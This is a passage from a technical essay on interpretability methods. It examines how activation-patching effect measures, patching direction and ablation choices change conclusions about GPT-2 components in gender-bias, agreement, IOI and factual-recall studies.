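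Pearl uses differences throughout, but notes in defining the controlled direct effect that a ratio or a proportional difference could be used instead. There is therefore some justification for using the same name for all the formulas below.

### A proportional change in odds

Vig and colleagues start from the odds of an answer that goes against a gender stereotype:

y = p(anti-stereotypical answer) / p(stereotypical answer).

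For "The nurse said that", this is p(he)/p(she). They then replace "nurse" with "man" and calculate

total effect = E[y(edited prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1].

For the indirect effect, they keep the original prompt but set the chosen neurons or heads to their values under the edited prompt. The rest of the formula is the same.

In their worked example, the probability of "he" is 3.1% and that of "she" is 22.4% after "The nurse said that". After "The man said that", they are 31.5% and 2.4%. The same change looks very different in other units:

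| Measure | "The nurse" | "The man" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of "he" over "she" | 0.138 | 13.1 | 93.8 (proportional change) |
| Probability of "he" | 3.1% | 31.5% | 28 points |
| Probability of "he", with the two pronouns rescaled to 100% | 12.2% | 92.9% | 81 points |
| Log odds of "he" over "she" | −1.98 | 2.57 | 4.55 |

(The paper prints 92.6 because it rounds the odds before dividing.)

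The size of the proportional change depends on the direction of the intervention. Going from "man" back to "nurse" gives 0.138/13.1 − 1, or −0.99, whereas the change in log odds keeps its size and reverses sign. The proportional change has no upper limit but cannot fall below −1.

This total effect also measures more than bias about nurses. It is one less than the product of the odds of "he" after "man" (13.1) and the odds of "she" after "nurse" (7.2). If a model had no bias about nurses, giving "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", replacing "nurse" with "man" would still produce a total effect of about 12. A model can therefore get a larger "gender bias" effect just by assigning higher odds to "he" after "man".

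#### Synergy or arithmetic?

Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically. In GPT-2 small, changing all neurons at the profession word had an effect of 112.3, while the effects of changing them separately added up to 4.0. But proportional effects compound, so the formula can produce such a gap without any interaction in log odds. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.0473 to the log odds, whatever the others do. Changing one neuron has an effect of exp(0.0473) − 1, or about 0.048, and the 100 separate effects sum to about 4.8. Changing all of them adds 4.73 to the log odds, for an effect of exp(4.73) − 1, or about 112. Real neurons may well interact, but the two published figures aren't enough to show that they do.

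Vig and colleagues conclude that attention heads, unlike neurons, act independently. The joint effect of all heads was within 11.3% of the sum of their separate effects, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. They measured this on Winobias, a set of sentences that test which person a pronoun refers to, where the total effect in GPT-2 small is only 0.25. Small effects compound very little. If two heads each raise the odds by 10%, their joint effect is 0.21, while the sum of their separate effects is 0.20. Neurons may therefore appear synergistic and heads independent partly because the effects differ in size between the two datasets.

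#### How robust were the results?

Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with three other measures, each calculated after rescaling the two answers' probabilities to sum to 1:

- the change in the difference between the two probabilities
- the largest log ratio between an answer's old and new probability
- the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes

They describe their results as "quite robust" to the choice of measure. This is fair for the ranking of models on Winobias, since all four measures put GPT-2 XL first and the smallest model, a distilled version of GPT-2, last. But the sizes of the differences depend on the measure. The effect in GPT-2 XL is 8.9 times that in the distilled model by the original measure, 4.2 times by the log ratio and 1.3 times by the total variation distance. They also note that effects look less concentrated in a few components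 under the alternative measures, although the relative pattern holds.

Two problems weaken the claim further. First, the tables of total effects under the alternatives cover only pronoun-resolution datasets, not the profession sentences, where the original measure reaches its most extreme values. Second, the published distances are inconsistent with their definition. For the distilled model, the largest log ratio averages 0.105. With only two answers, the average distance can then be at most about 0.05, but the table lists 0.358, so the code probably calculated something else.

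### A difference in probability

Meng and colleagues subtract. If P(o) is the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P*(o) its probability in the corrupted run, and P*restored(o) its probability when one state in the corrupted run takes its clean value, then

total effect = P(o) − P*(o)

indirect effect = P*restored(o) − P*(o).

The average probability was 27.0% in clean runs and 8.47% in corrupted runs. The published total effect of 18.6% is the difference between the two, apart from rounding, so it is in percentage points. The indirect effect of 8.7% for a single state in layer 15 is also in percentage points, and an increase of that size roughly doubles the corrupted-run probability.

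Average indirect effects are hard to compare even within the paper. Meng and colleagues report 6.6% for MLPs and 1.6% for attention at the last token of the subject, and use the contrast to argue that MLPs recall facts. They restored about ten neighbouring layers at once to get these figures, because restoring single MLP or attention outputs had negligible effects. The 8.7% comes from restoring one state. In an appendix, they report an average probability of 15.0% after that restoration, which implies an effect of only about 6.5 points. When they pick the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the probability averages 19.5%, an effect of 11 points. Choosing the best layer for each prompt before averaging always gives a result at least as high as choosing one layer after averaging.

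Researchers still use this formula. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on arithmetic in which symbols change meaning from one sequence to the next. They took one sequence where the model could copy the answer from earlier in the text and one where it couldn't, and patched each attention head from the first into the second. One head had an average indirect effect of 0.91, and no other head exceeded 0.08. When the model could copy only from the same sum in reverse order ("ba" for "ab"), that head's effect was 0.48.

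The unit is the same as in Meng and colleagues, so this head moved the answer's probability about ten times as far as the layer-15 state did (0.91 against 0.087). This does not show that the head accounts for ten times as much of its model's behaviour. In the factual experiment, undoing the entire corruption raised the probability by only 0.186, so we would not expect any effect there to be close to 0.91.

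*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a third formula to study neurons that respond to singular and plural words. It sets a neuron to zero, then divides the change in a word's probability by the smaller of the old and new probabilities. Doubling the probability scores 1 and halving it scores −1, so an increase and a decrease by the same factor get scores of the same size. In the formula of Vig and colleagues, halving the odds scores −0.5, and a score of −1 means that the odds have fallen to zero.

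The running example shows how much the choice between dividing and subtracting matters. Switching the whole prompt raises the log odds from −4 to +4, and the patch raises them from −4 to −2.

| Formula | Total effect | Indirect effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional change in odds | exp(8) − 1 = 2,980 | exp(2) − 1 = 6.4 |
| Change in probability | 0.964 | 0.101 |
| Change in log odds | 8 | 2 |

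The indirect effect is only about 0.2% of the total in the first row, against 10% and 25% in the other two.

### Is grammar stronger than gender bias?

Finlayson and colleagues applied the proportional formula to verb agreement. After "The athlete", for example, GPT-2 should prefer "confuses" to "confuse". Their y is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, and they edit the prompt by switching the subject between singular and plural. The form that was wrong then becomes right, so for each pair of prompts

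total effect = 1 / (y(singular) × y(plural)) − 1.

If the model favours the right form by 30 to 1 after the singular subject and by 40 to 1 after the plural one, the total effect is 30 × 40 − 1, or 1,199.

When the verb directly followed its subject, they found average total effects between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the size of GPT-2. They call these effects "far higher" than the values below 250 that Vig and colleagues found for gender bias. They consider the gap unsurprising because GPT-2's training rewards it for predicting grammatical text.

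The two papers use the same formula on the same family of models, so they are easier to compare than most. Their averages are still hard to interpret, because a few prompts can dominate a mean of ratios. For example, suppose an edit adds 2 to the log odds on each of nine prompts and 8 on a tenth. The proportional effect is 6.4 on each of the nine and 2,980 on the tenth. The mean effect is 304, and the tenth prompt accounts for 98% of it. The mean change in log odds is 2.6, which on a single prompt would correspond to an effect of about 12.

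Vig and colleagues chose a proportional measure for the profession sentences to control for the high variance of the odds across examples. Dividing by the original odds removes differences that affect both prompts equally, but it also gives very large scores to prompts whose original odds are close to zero. The odds for the edited prompts vary widely too. With "man" as the subject, the odds of "he" over "she" ranged from 3.0 to 55.4 across the 17 sentence templates.

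The mix of professions also affects the average. In GPT-2 small, the published averages are 129 for stereotypically female professions, 15 for stereotypically male ones and 112 overall. Male professions make up about four fifths of the list, so the overall average should be about 35. The column labels are probably swapped, since giving the larger weight to 129 instead yields about 109. Either way, a dataset with equal numbers of each would have an average of 72.

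#### What logarithms can and can't recover

A reader might hope to remove the distortion by taking the logarithm of the published average. That gives only an upper limit. If R is the factor by which an edit multiplies the odds on one prompt, Jensen's inequality states that

E[ln R] ≤ ln E[R],

with equality only when R is the same on every prompt. The average change in log odds is therefore at most ln(1 + average total effect):

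| Experiment | Average total effect | Average change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias, profession sentences, GPT-2 small | 112 | At most 4.7 |
| Gender bias, profession sentences, GPT-2 XL | 225 | At most 5.4 |
| Verb agreement, low end | 1,000 | At most 6.9 |
| Verb agreement, high end | 5,000 | At most 8.5 |

The limits are much closer together than the effects, and they don't establish which average change is larger. Suppose that switching the subject multiplies the odds by 10,000 on one prompt in ten and changes nothing on the others. The average total effect is 1,000, but the log odds change by only 0.92 on average. If replacing a profession multiplied the odds by 101 on every prompt, the average total effect would be 100, but the log odds would change by 4.6. Such extreme skew is unlikely for simple grammar, which GPT-2 usually gets right, but the published averages can't rule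 it out.

Skew might also help explain an odd result from Finlayson and colleagues. Larger models tend to get agreement right more often, yet they did not have larger total effects. When one or two adverbs separated the subject from the verb, the two smallest models had the largest effects. The researchers infer that higher accuracy doesn't imply a wider margin between the two verb forms. They may be right, but a few prompts with extreme ratios in the small models could produce the same averages.

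The comparison supports only the claim that, on these prompts, switching a subject's number multiplies the odds between two verb forms by a larger factor, on average, than replacing a profession with "man" or "woman" does for the odds between two pronouns. It doesn't show that a typical preference is 4 or 20 times as strong. It also doesn't show that grammar causes the difference, since the verb experiment combines two grammatical preferences while the gender experiment combines a stereotype with the meaning of "man" or "woman".

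Vig and colleagues provide the best reason for caution. For GPT-2 small, they report a total effect of 112 on the profession sentences and 0.25 on Winobias. Both datasets test gender bias, yet the effects differ by a factor of about 450, far more than the gap between gender bias and verb agreement. This is why they warn about comparing datasets. They suggest that a single profession word is a more explicit source of bias than the relations between people in a longer sentence.

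The measurements differ in other ways too. A Winobias prompt such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming", and the edit changes "she" to "he". Vig and colleagues score a continuation of several tokens by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If both continuations have two tokens, this replaces the odds with their square root, which shrinks the effect. They also exclude Winobias examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the positive ones. Including all 160 examples lowers the effect from 0.25 to 0.12 in GPT-2 small and from 0.118 to 0.012 in the distilled model.

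The table below lists the formulas for the effect on a single prompt. "Before" is the unmodified reference run. "After" is the run on the other prompt for a total effect, or the run with the changed component for an indirect effect.

| Paper | Formula | Range | Unit | A value of 1 means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | y(after) / y(before) − 1, where y = p(anti-stereotypical) / p(stereotypical) | −1 to infinity | Multiples of the original odds | The odds of the anti-stereotypical answer doubled |
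| Finlayson and colleagues; Mueller and colleagues | The same, where y = p(wrong verb form) / p(right verb form) for the original subject | −1 to infinity | Multiples of the original odds | The odds of the originally wrong form doubled |
| Meng and colleagues; Todd and colleagues | p(after) − p(before) for the clean prompt's answer | −1 to 1 | Probability | The answer went from impossible to certain |
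| Niu, Liu and colleagues | (p(after) − p(before)) / the smaller of the two | No limit in either direction | Multiples of the smaller probability | The word's probability doubled |

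## Restoring and removing: why the two directions of patching disagree

An indirect effect also depends on which prompt the rest of the model is processing when the researcher changes a component. This is the corrupted prompt in denoising and the clean prompt in noising. The two effects usually differ in size, even though both procedures move the same component between the same two values. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score the answers of other models), uses noising by default and lists denoising as "the symmetric choice", which is accurate for the procedures but usually not for their effects.

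### Four runs

The running example has included three runs so far. The missing one is a noising run, on the clean prompt with the component at its corrupted value. Say that it gives log odds of +1:

| | Component at corrupted value | Component at clean value |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model on the corrupted prompt | −4 | −2 |
| Rest of the model on the clean prompt | +1 | +4 |

Denoising moves along the top row and gains 2. Noising moves back along the bottom row and loses 3. In the notation of the previous section, let x be the clean prompt, x* the corrupted prompt and Z the component's value:

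- **Pure indirect effect (denoising):** Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) = −2 − (−4) = 2
- **Natural indirect effect (noising):** Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x*)) = 4 − 1 = 3
- **Pure direct effect:** Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) = 1 − (−4) = 5
- **Interaction:** the natural indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect = 3 − 2 = 1

Going from −4 to +1 and then to +4 covers the total effect of 8, so the total equals the pure direct effect plus the natural indirect effect. Splitting the natural indirect effect into its two parts gives

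total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction = 2 + 5 + 1.

The drug example in the previous section splits in the same way, into 10 + 30 + 10 points.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove these identities for attention heads and MLPs. Interaction can arise in any transformer because later layers compute a nonlinear function of everything in the residual stream.

Two papers can both report a "natural indirect effect" and mean opposite directions of patching. Pearl uses this term for the quantity that equals 2 here. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for the one that equals 3. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele because noising is more common in practice. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses the clearer terms "pure natural"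 and "total natural" indirect effect. Below, "pure" always refers to denoising and "natural" to noising.

The word "pure" also makes the effect sound more independent than it is. Its size depends on the state of the rest of the model, which here is the corrupted state, even though Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe it as the effect that flows exclusively through the component. Unlike a drug trial, where giving no treatment is an obvious baseline, a pair of prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum has no obvious baseline. If a researcher swaps the labels "clean" and "corrupted", denoising becomes noising, and the component's pure effect changes from 2 to 3.

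### Components that need each other and components that replace each other

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement with a component C that receives input from A and B and is the only one of the three connected to the output. In an AND structure, C works only if both inputs are clean. In an OR structure, either is enough. If the full behaviour counts as 1 and its absence as 0, patching A gives these results:

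| How C combines A and B | Denoising A | Noising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum, half from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Denoising misses A in the AND structure because B is still corrupted. Noising misses A in the OR structure because B is still clean and can produce the behaviour alone. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it.

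Medicine has AND structures too. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats Pearl and Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins has any effect on the disease without the other, so the pure direct and indirect effects are both zero and the entire benefit comes from the interaction.

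A single successful denoising patch may also identify only the last step of a longer mechanism. In another invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, since the neuron still receives the wrong second word. Denoising the neuron restores the whole answer, because its value from the clean prompt already reflects both words.

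Backup heads resemble an imperfect OR structure. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups make up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, noising a head that contributes 1 to the logit difference would change the logit difference by only about 0.3.

Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that noising can recover all the inputs to an AND structure or a sum, but not all the inputs to an OR structure. A method that prunes connections one at a time can remove the first of two redundant inputs without changing the output, but must then keep the second. Chen and colleagues propose finding a circuit in each direction and comparing the two. They classify connections that appear only under noising as AND, those that appear only under denoising as OR, and those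 that appear under both as additive. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. If the noising search keeps more connections, some additive ones will be misclassified as AND.

### How large can the interaction be?

Real components rarely behave like perfect logic gates, so the size of the interaction matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K.

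Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything else that reaches the same point in the residual stream. K is the largest second derivative of the output metric with respect to the residual stream, over the region between the four runs.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for small changes, where a component's effect is roughly the slope of the metric multiplied by δ_M. Moving the rest of the model by δ_B changes that slope by at most K × ‖δ_B‖, so it changes the component's effect by at most K × ‖δ_B‖ × ‖δ_M‖. If either change is zero, or if the later layers act linearly in this region, the two directions of patching agree exactly. Halving both δ_M and δ_B cuts this limit to a quarter but only roughly halves the effect, so interaction should matter less for very similar prompts. Large changes allow a large interaction but don't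 guarantee one.

Some artificial models have almost no interaction. Tracr compiles hand-written programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting models to test circuit-finding methods because the right answer is known. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions below 0.00001 for every component and input pair they examined. Testing a method on these models therefore leaves out much of the difficulty that trained language models present.

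To see how far the directions disagree in trained models, they patched every attention head both ways and compared the rankings. These are the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order:

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names swap roles | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
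| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

A gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues fell in between, at 0.603 in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are, an explanation consistent with their upper limit.

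Symmetry could explain some of it too. In the first two tasks, the corrupted prompt is a valid question with the opposite answer, so either prompt can serve as the clean one. In the running example, swapping the prompts and treating the other answer as correct reverses the sign of every log odds. Denoising then has an effect of 3 and noising an effect of 2, so the interaction changes from +1 to −1. If a dataset contains each pair in both orders, the two directions have the same average effect (2.5 in this example), however strong the interaction is on individual prompts. The other tasks lack this symmetry. The published correlations compare averages for each head, so they can't separate the two explanations.

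Rank correlation also gives the same weight to heads that barely matter as to important ones, and the order of the minor heads may be close to arbitrary. So a low correlation alone doesn't prove that the two directions disagree about the important heads. To show that, we need to compare the heads that each direction ranks highest.

### The same heads in both directions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence template but used unrelated names, none of them repeated. The effects below are average changes in logit difference, and the 144 heads are ranked from most helpful to most harmful. L9H9 means layer 9, head 9.

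| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Natural effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by natural effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
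| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

(Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here they help the model detect the repeated name.)

The two directions disagree even about the highest-ranked heads. L9H9 is the most helpful head by denoising, but removing it from the clean run produces a drop of only 0.294. L9H6 is the second most helpful by denoising and the third most harmful by noising. L8H6 ranks first by noising but has no measurable effect by denoising.

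No single backup head explains much of why removing L9H9 has such a small effect, since knocking out any one of the eight increases that effect by at most 0.15. The Negative Name Movers may explain more. One of them, L10H7, lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 once the three Name Movers are removed. Removing a Name Mover may therefore also weaken the heads that counteract it.

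The pure effect varies so much across prompt pairs that, for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average.

#### Removing several heads at once

Components can also interact when patched together. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads had the smaller effect in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

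The explanation lies in the other 118 heads. While the circuit is intact, ablating them costs 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, ablating them gains 1.08, because they now push the model towards the wrong name. No single number can describe what those heads contribute. (How this affects scores for whole circuits is a matter for a later section.)

To measure the interaction between two components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the performance drop from ablating both and subtract the drops from ablating each alone. In the greater-than task, the drop is 0.374 for the MLP in layer 1 and 0.517 for the one in layer 2. Ablating both produces a drop of 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates their joint importance.

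The sign of the interaction between two removals can be confusing because it is the reverse of the sign in the AND and OR table. If C needs both A and B, removing either one causes a loss of 1 and removing both also causes a loss of 1, so the interaction is −1. The S-Inhibition heads show this pattern with the earlier heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 pairs have a negative interaction, because removing one head reduces the other's contribution.

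These pairwise tests also complicate the OR account of backup heads. Four of the backups behave much like Name Movers and have a negative interaction with the rest of the model, as we would expect from redundant heads. Yet for three of them, ablating the Name Movers changes the effect of removing the head by less than 0.02. Another backup, L10H2, has a small interaction with the rest of the model (−0.07), but ablating the Name Movers raises its natural effect from 0.05 to 0.31. The four runs for a head can show that its effect depends on context, but not which other heads are responsible.

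### Additive on which scale?

Whether two components interact also depends on the output metric. Take two components that each triple the odds of the right answer, whatever the other does, and start from even odds:

| Scale | Neither | One | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Odds | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.50 = −0.10 |

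The components are independent in log odds, synergistic in odds and partly redundant in probability. The probability result also depends on the starting point. If the odds start at 1 to 27, the probability is 0.036 with neither component, 0.10 with one and 0.25 with both, so the interaction is positive, at 0.086.

A claim that effects are "additive" or "synergistic" is therefore incomplete without a scale. Vig and colleagues' figures for neurons show synergy in odds, but not necessarily in log odds (see the previous section). If two components independently multiply the odds by r and s, the excess is (r − 1)(s − 1). When r and s are both 3, this gives the 4 in the table.

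To test their claim about attention heads more directly, Vig and colleagues compared each head's effect under the original Winobias prompts with its effect under the edited ones, which amounts to comparing the two directions of patching. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variance. The directions agreed well on average, though less well for individual heads and sentences. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the agreement to the edit, which changes only "she" to "he". The effects are also too small for the scale to matter much. The test is good evidence that these heads have nearly additive effects on these sentences, but weak evidence that heads act independently in general.

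Some interactions remain when the scale changes. If restoring a head raises the log odds in the corrupted run and removing it also raises them in the clean run, both interventions also raise the odds and the probability in a two-answer model, because all three measures rise and fall together. Rescaling therefore can't make a head look additive if it helps in one context and harms in another. L9H6 has this pattern on average, but the averages don't show how many individual prompts have it. An interaction also remains under rescaling when the effect is exactly zero in one direction and nonzero in the other, as in the AND and OR structures.

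### Should researchers remove the interaction?

One could treat interaction as contamination and rank components by their pure effects. One reason to do so is that noising moves the four backup heads that resemble Name Movers from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–128, and L9H9 from first to twelfth. A researcher who kept only the heads with the largest natural effects could miss many of the heads that write the answer.

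All nine heads that detect the repeated name (the Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction heads) rank in the top 26 by natural effect, but only L5H5 does by pure effect, in 19th place. Pure effects miss most of these heads because the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring one of the heads gives the rest of the model nothing it can use.

Using more similar prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because the two rankings then agree as a result of both missing the same heads. When the names merely swap roles, the interaction nearly disappears from the averages and the rankings almost match. But the natural effect then leaves all four Induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated.

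Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that interaction often reflects a real process. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, and the whole effect is interaction. High doses of radiation can damage the gonads and cause infertility even after the exposure ends, which is a pure indirect effect. A doctor would want to know which kind of damage a patient has, because stopping the exposure helps only with the first. The heads that detect a repeated name are like the inflamed oesophagus because their output matters only while the rest of the model is processing a suitable prompt.

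Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view and recommend using interaction as a diagnostic. This seems right, particularly since measuring interaction for single components takes little compute. Patching 144 heads in one direction takes 146 runs per pair of prompts, including the two unmodified runs, and patching them in both directions takes 290. Readers can't recover one direction's effect from the other's, but if a paper reports the average total effect and both average indirect effects as differences on one scale, they can calculate the interaction and the pure direct effect themselves.

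Interactions within groups are much harder to measure. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest grouping heads by function to narrow the search. That worked for the IOI circuit because researchers had already established the groups by knocking out heads in combination. Nobody has done this for most other behaviours.

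## Which counterfactual: corrupted prompts, replacement values and the size of the change

An effect is always relative to the value that replaced the activation. In the previous section, noising lowered the log odds from +4 to +1, but this loss of 3 depends on the component's output on the corrupted prompt. Suppose that output is a single number, 5 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, and that each unit adds 1 to the log odds while the rest of the model processes the clean prompt. Other replacement values then give other effects:

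| Replacement for the clean value of 5 | Log odds afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5, the average over the two prompts | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| 2, the value on the corrupted prompt | +1 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −5 |

The component, the prompt and the metric are the same in every row, yet only the replacement with zero changes the model's answer.

### What each replacement removes and keeps

A researcher can alter the prompt and let the model compute the replacement value, or can write a value in directly. These are the common methods:

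| Method | Procedure | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the input vectors of key tokens, typically with three times those vectors' standard deviation | Most of the information in those tokens | The other tokens |
| Token swap | Replace key tokens with related ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" | Only what differs between the two prompts | The sentence form and the kind of question |
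| Unrelated names (IOI) | Replace all the names with different ones and repeat none | Which names occur, and the repetition | The rest of the sentence |
| Zero ablation | Set the component's output to zero | Everything the component writes | Nothing from the component |
| Mean ablation | Use the component's average output over a reference set | Whatever varies from prompt to prompt | The average |
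| Resample ablation | Use the component's output on another prompt | Information about the current prompt | A realistic value, which carries information about the other prompt |

Papers sometimes use the same name for different ablations. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use "resample ablation" when the replacement value comes from a random prompt, and "counterfactual ablation" when it comes from an altered copy of the current prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" for the altered copy. The two papers also use different reference sets for mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over corrupted prompts, whereas Li and Janson average over ordinary prompts from the task.

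A component's output is μ + δ(x), where μ is its average and δ(x) is the part that varies with the prompt x. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). A head that writes the same vector on every prompt therefore has no effect under mean ablation but may have a large one under zero ablation. The usual objection to zero ablation is that zero need not be a neutral value for the model.

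How much this matters depends on the size of μ. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most associated with a grammatical rule and compared the drops in accuracy under the two methods. The drops had a correlation of at least 0.988 in most models, where the average activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ significantly from zero. Much of the evidence about patching methods comes from GPT-2, so it may exaggerate how much this choice matters in other models.

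Even "zero ablation of a head" can mean zeroing the head's slice of numbers either before or after the attention layer's output projection. This projection is a matrix that mixes the heads' outputs, which the layer has placed side by side. After the projection, each slice contains contributions from every head, so only zeroing before it isolates one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two procedures on a copying task. Their effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The ranking from zeroing before the projection was stable on held-out data, with a rank correlation of 0.974 over 144 heads.

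#### Deleting information and inserting it

According to Li and Janson, a replacement can do damage by deleting information that the model needed. It can also "spoof" later layers by inserting information that is false or that conflicts with the rest of the activations. A token swap does both by design, because the patched head carries a signal for the other answer.

Optimal ablation is designed to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. It replaces the component's output with the constant that brings the ablated model's predictions closest to the full model's, on average over the task. No replacement chosen independently of the current prompt can do less damage on average, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best constant.

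On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of its loss under resample ablation and 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, so zero ablation caused about nine times as much loss as necessary. The methods also rank components differently. The rank correlation with the ranking from prompts with unrelated names was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

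Li and Janson attribute all the excess damage to spoofing. This follows from their definitions, but optimal ablation is still not a neutral measure of importance. The best constant for IOI prompts may carry useful information, for instance that a name should come next. A component that supplies this information on every prompt would then appear unimportant. Optimal ablation is therefore a poor measure of a component's total contribution to the task, although it is a good measure of the part that varies from prompt to prompt.

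### Noise against token swaps

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested whether noise and token swaps lead to the same conclusions. They repeated the factual-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with token swaps, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise. Meng and colleagues had used noise when they argued that middle-layer MLPs recall facts, so their evidence looks weaker with token swaps.

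Whether noise or token swaps produce more concentrated effects depends on the task. When GPT-J added or subtracted numbers, the effects were up to four times more concentrated with token swaps than with noise, but for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Readers therefore can't use a fixed factor to convert results from one method to the other.

On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary". When they measured effects in probability, replacement revealed three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and one of the three Name Movers, while noise revealed two S-Inhibition Heads and no Name Movers. Only noise revealed a Duplicate Token Head. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by signalling the repeated name.

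Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give the right name 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, they do the same with the two names exchanged, but with noise they give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. This is weak evidence of a broken mechanism, because the noise has hidden which name occurs twice, and even an intact model would have little information for choosing between them.

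In a second, more telling test, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads, which largely determine where the Name Movers attend. This recovered the whole logit difference after corruption by a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after corruption by noise (0.49). If noise had only removed the information that these heads pass on, restoring their outputs should have worked about as well in both cases.

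Token swaps also have a stronger effect than noise, because they add evidence for the other name. The right name had an average probability of 0.48 in clean runs, 0.13 with noise and 0.03 with the swap. Unnormalised effects from the two methods therefore come from different total changes. Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps, with noise only if no suitable tokens of equal length exist. This is sound advice for studying how a model chooses between two answers.

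### Which token, and how many layers

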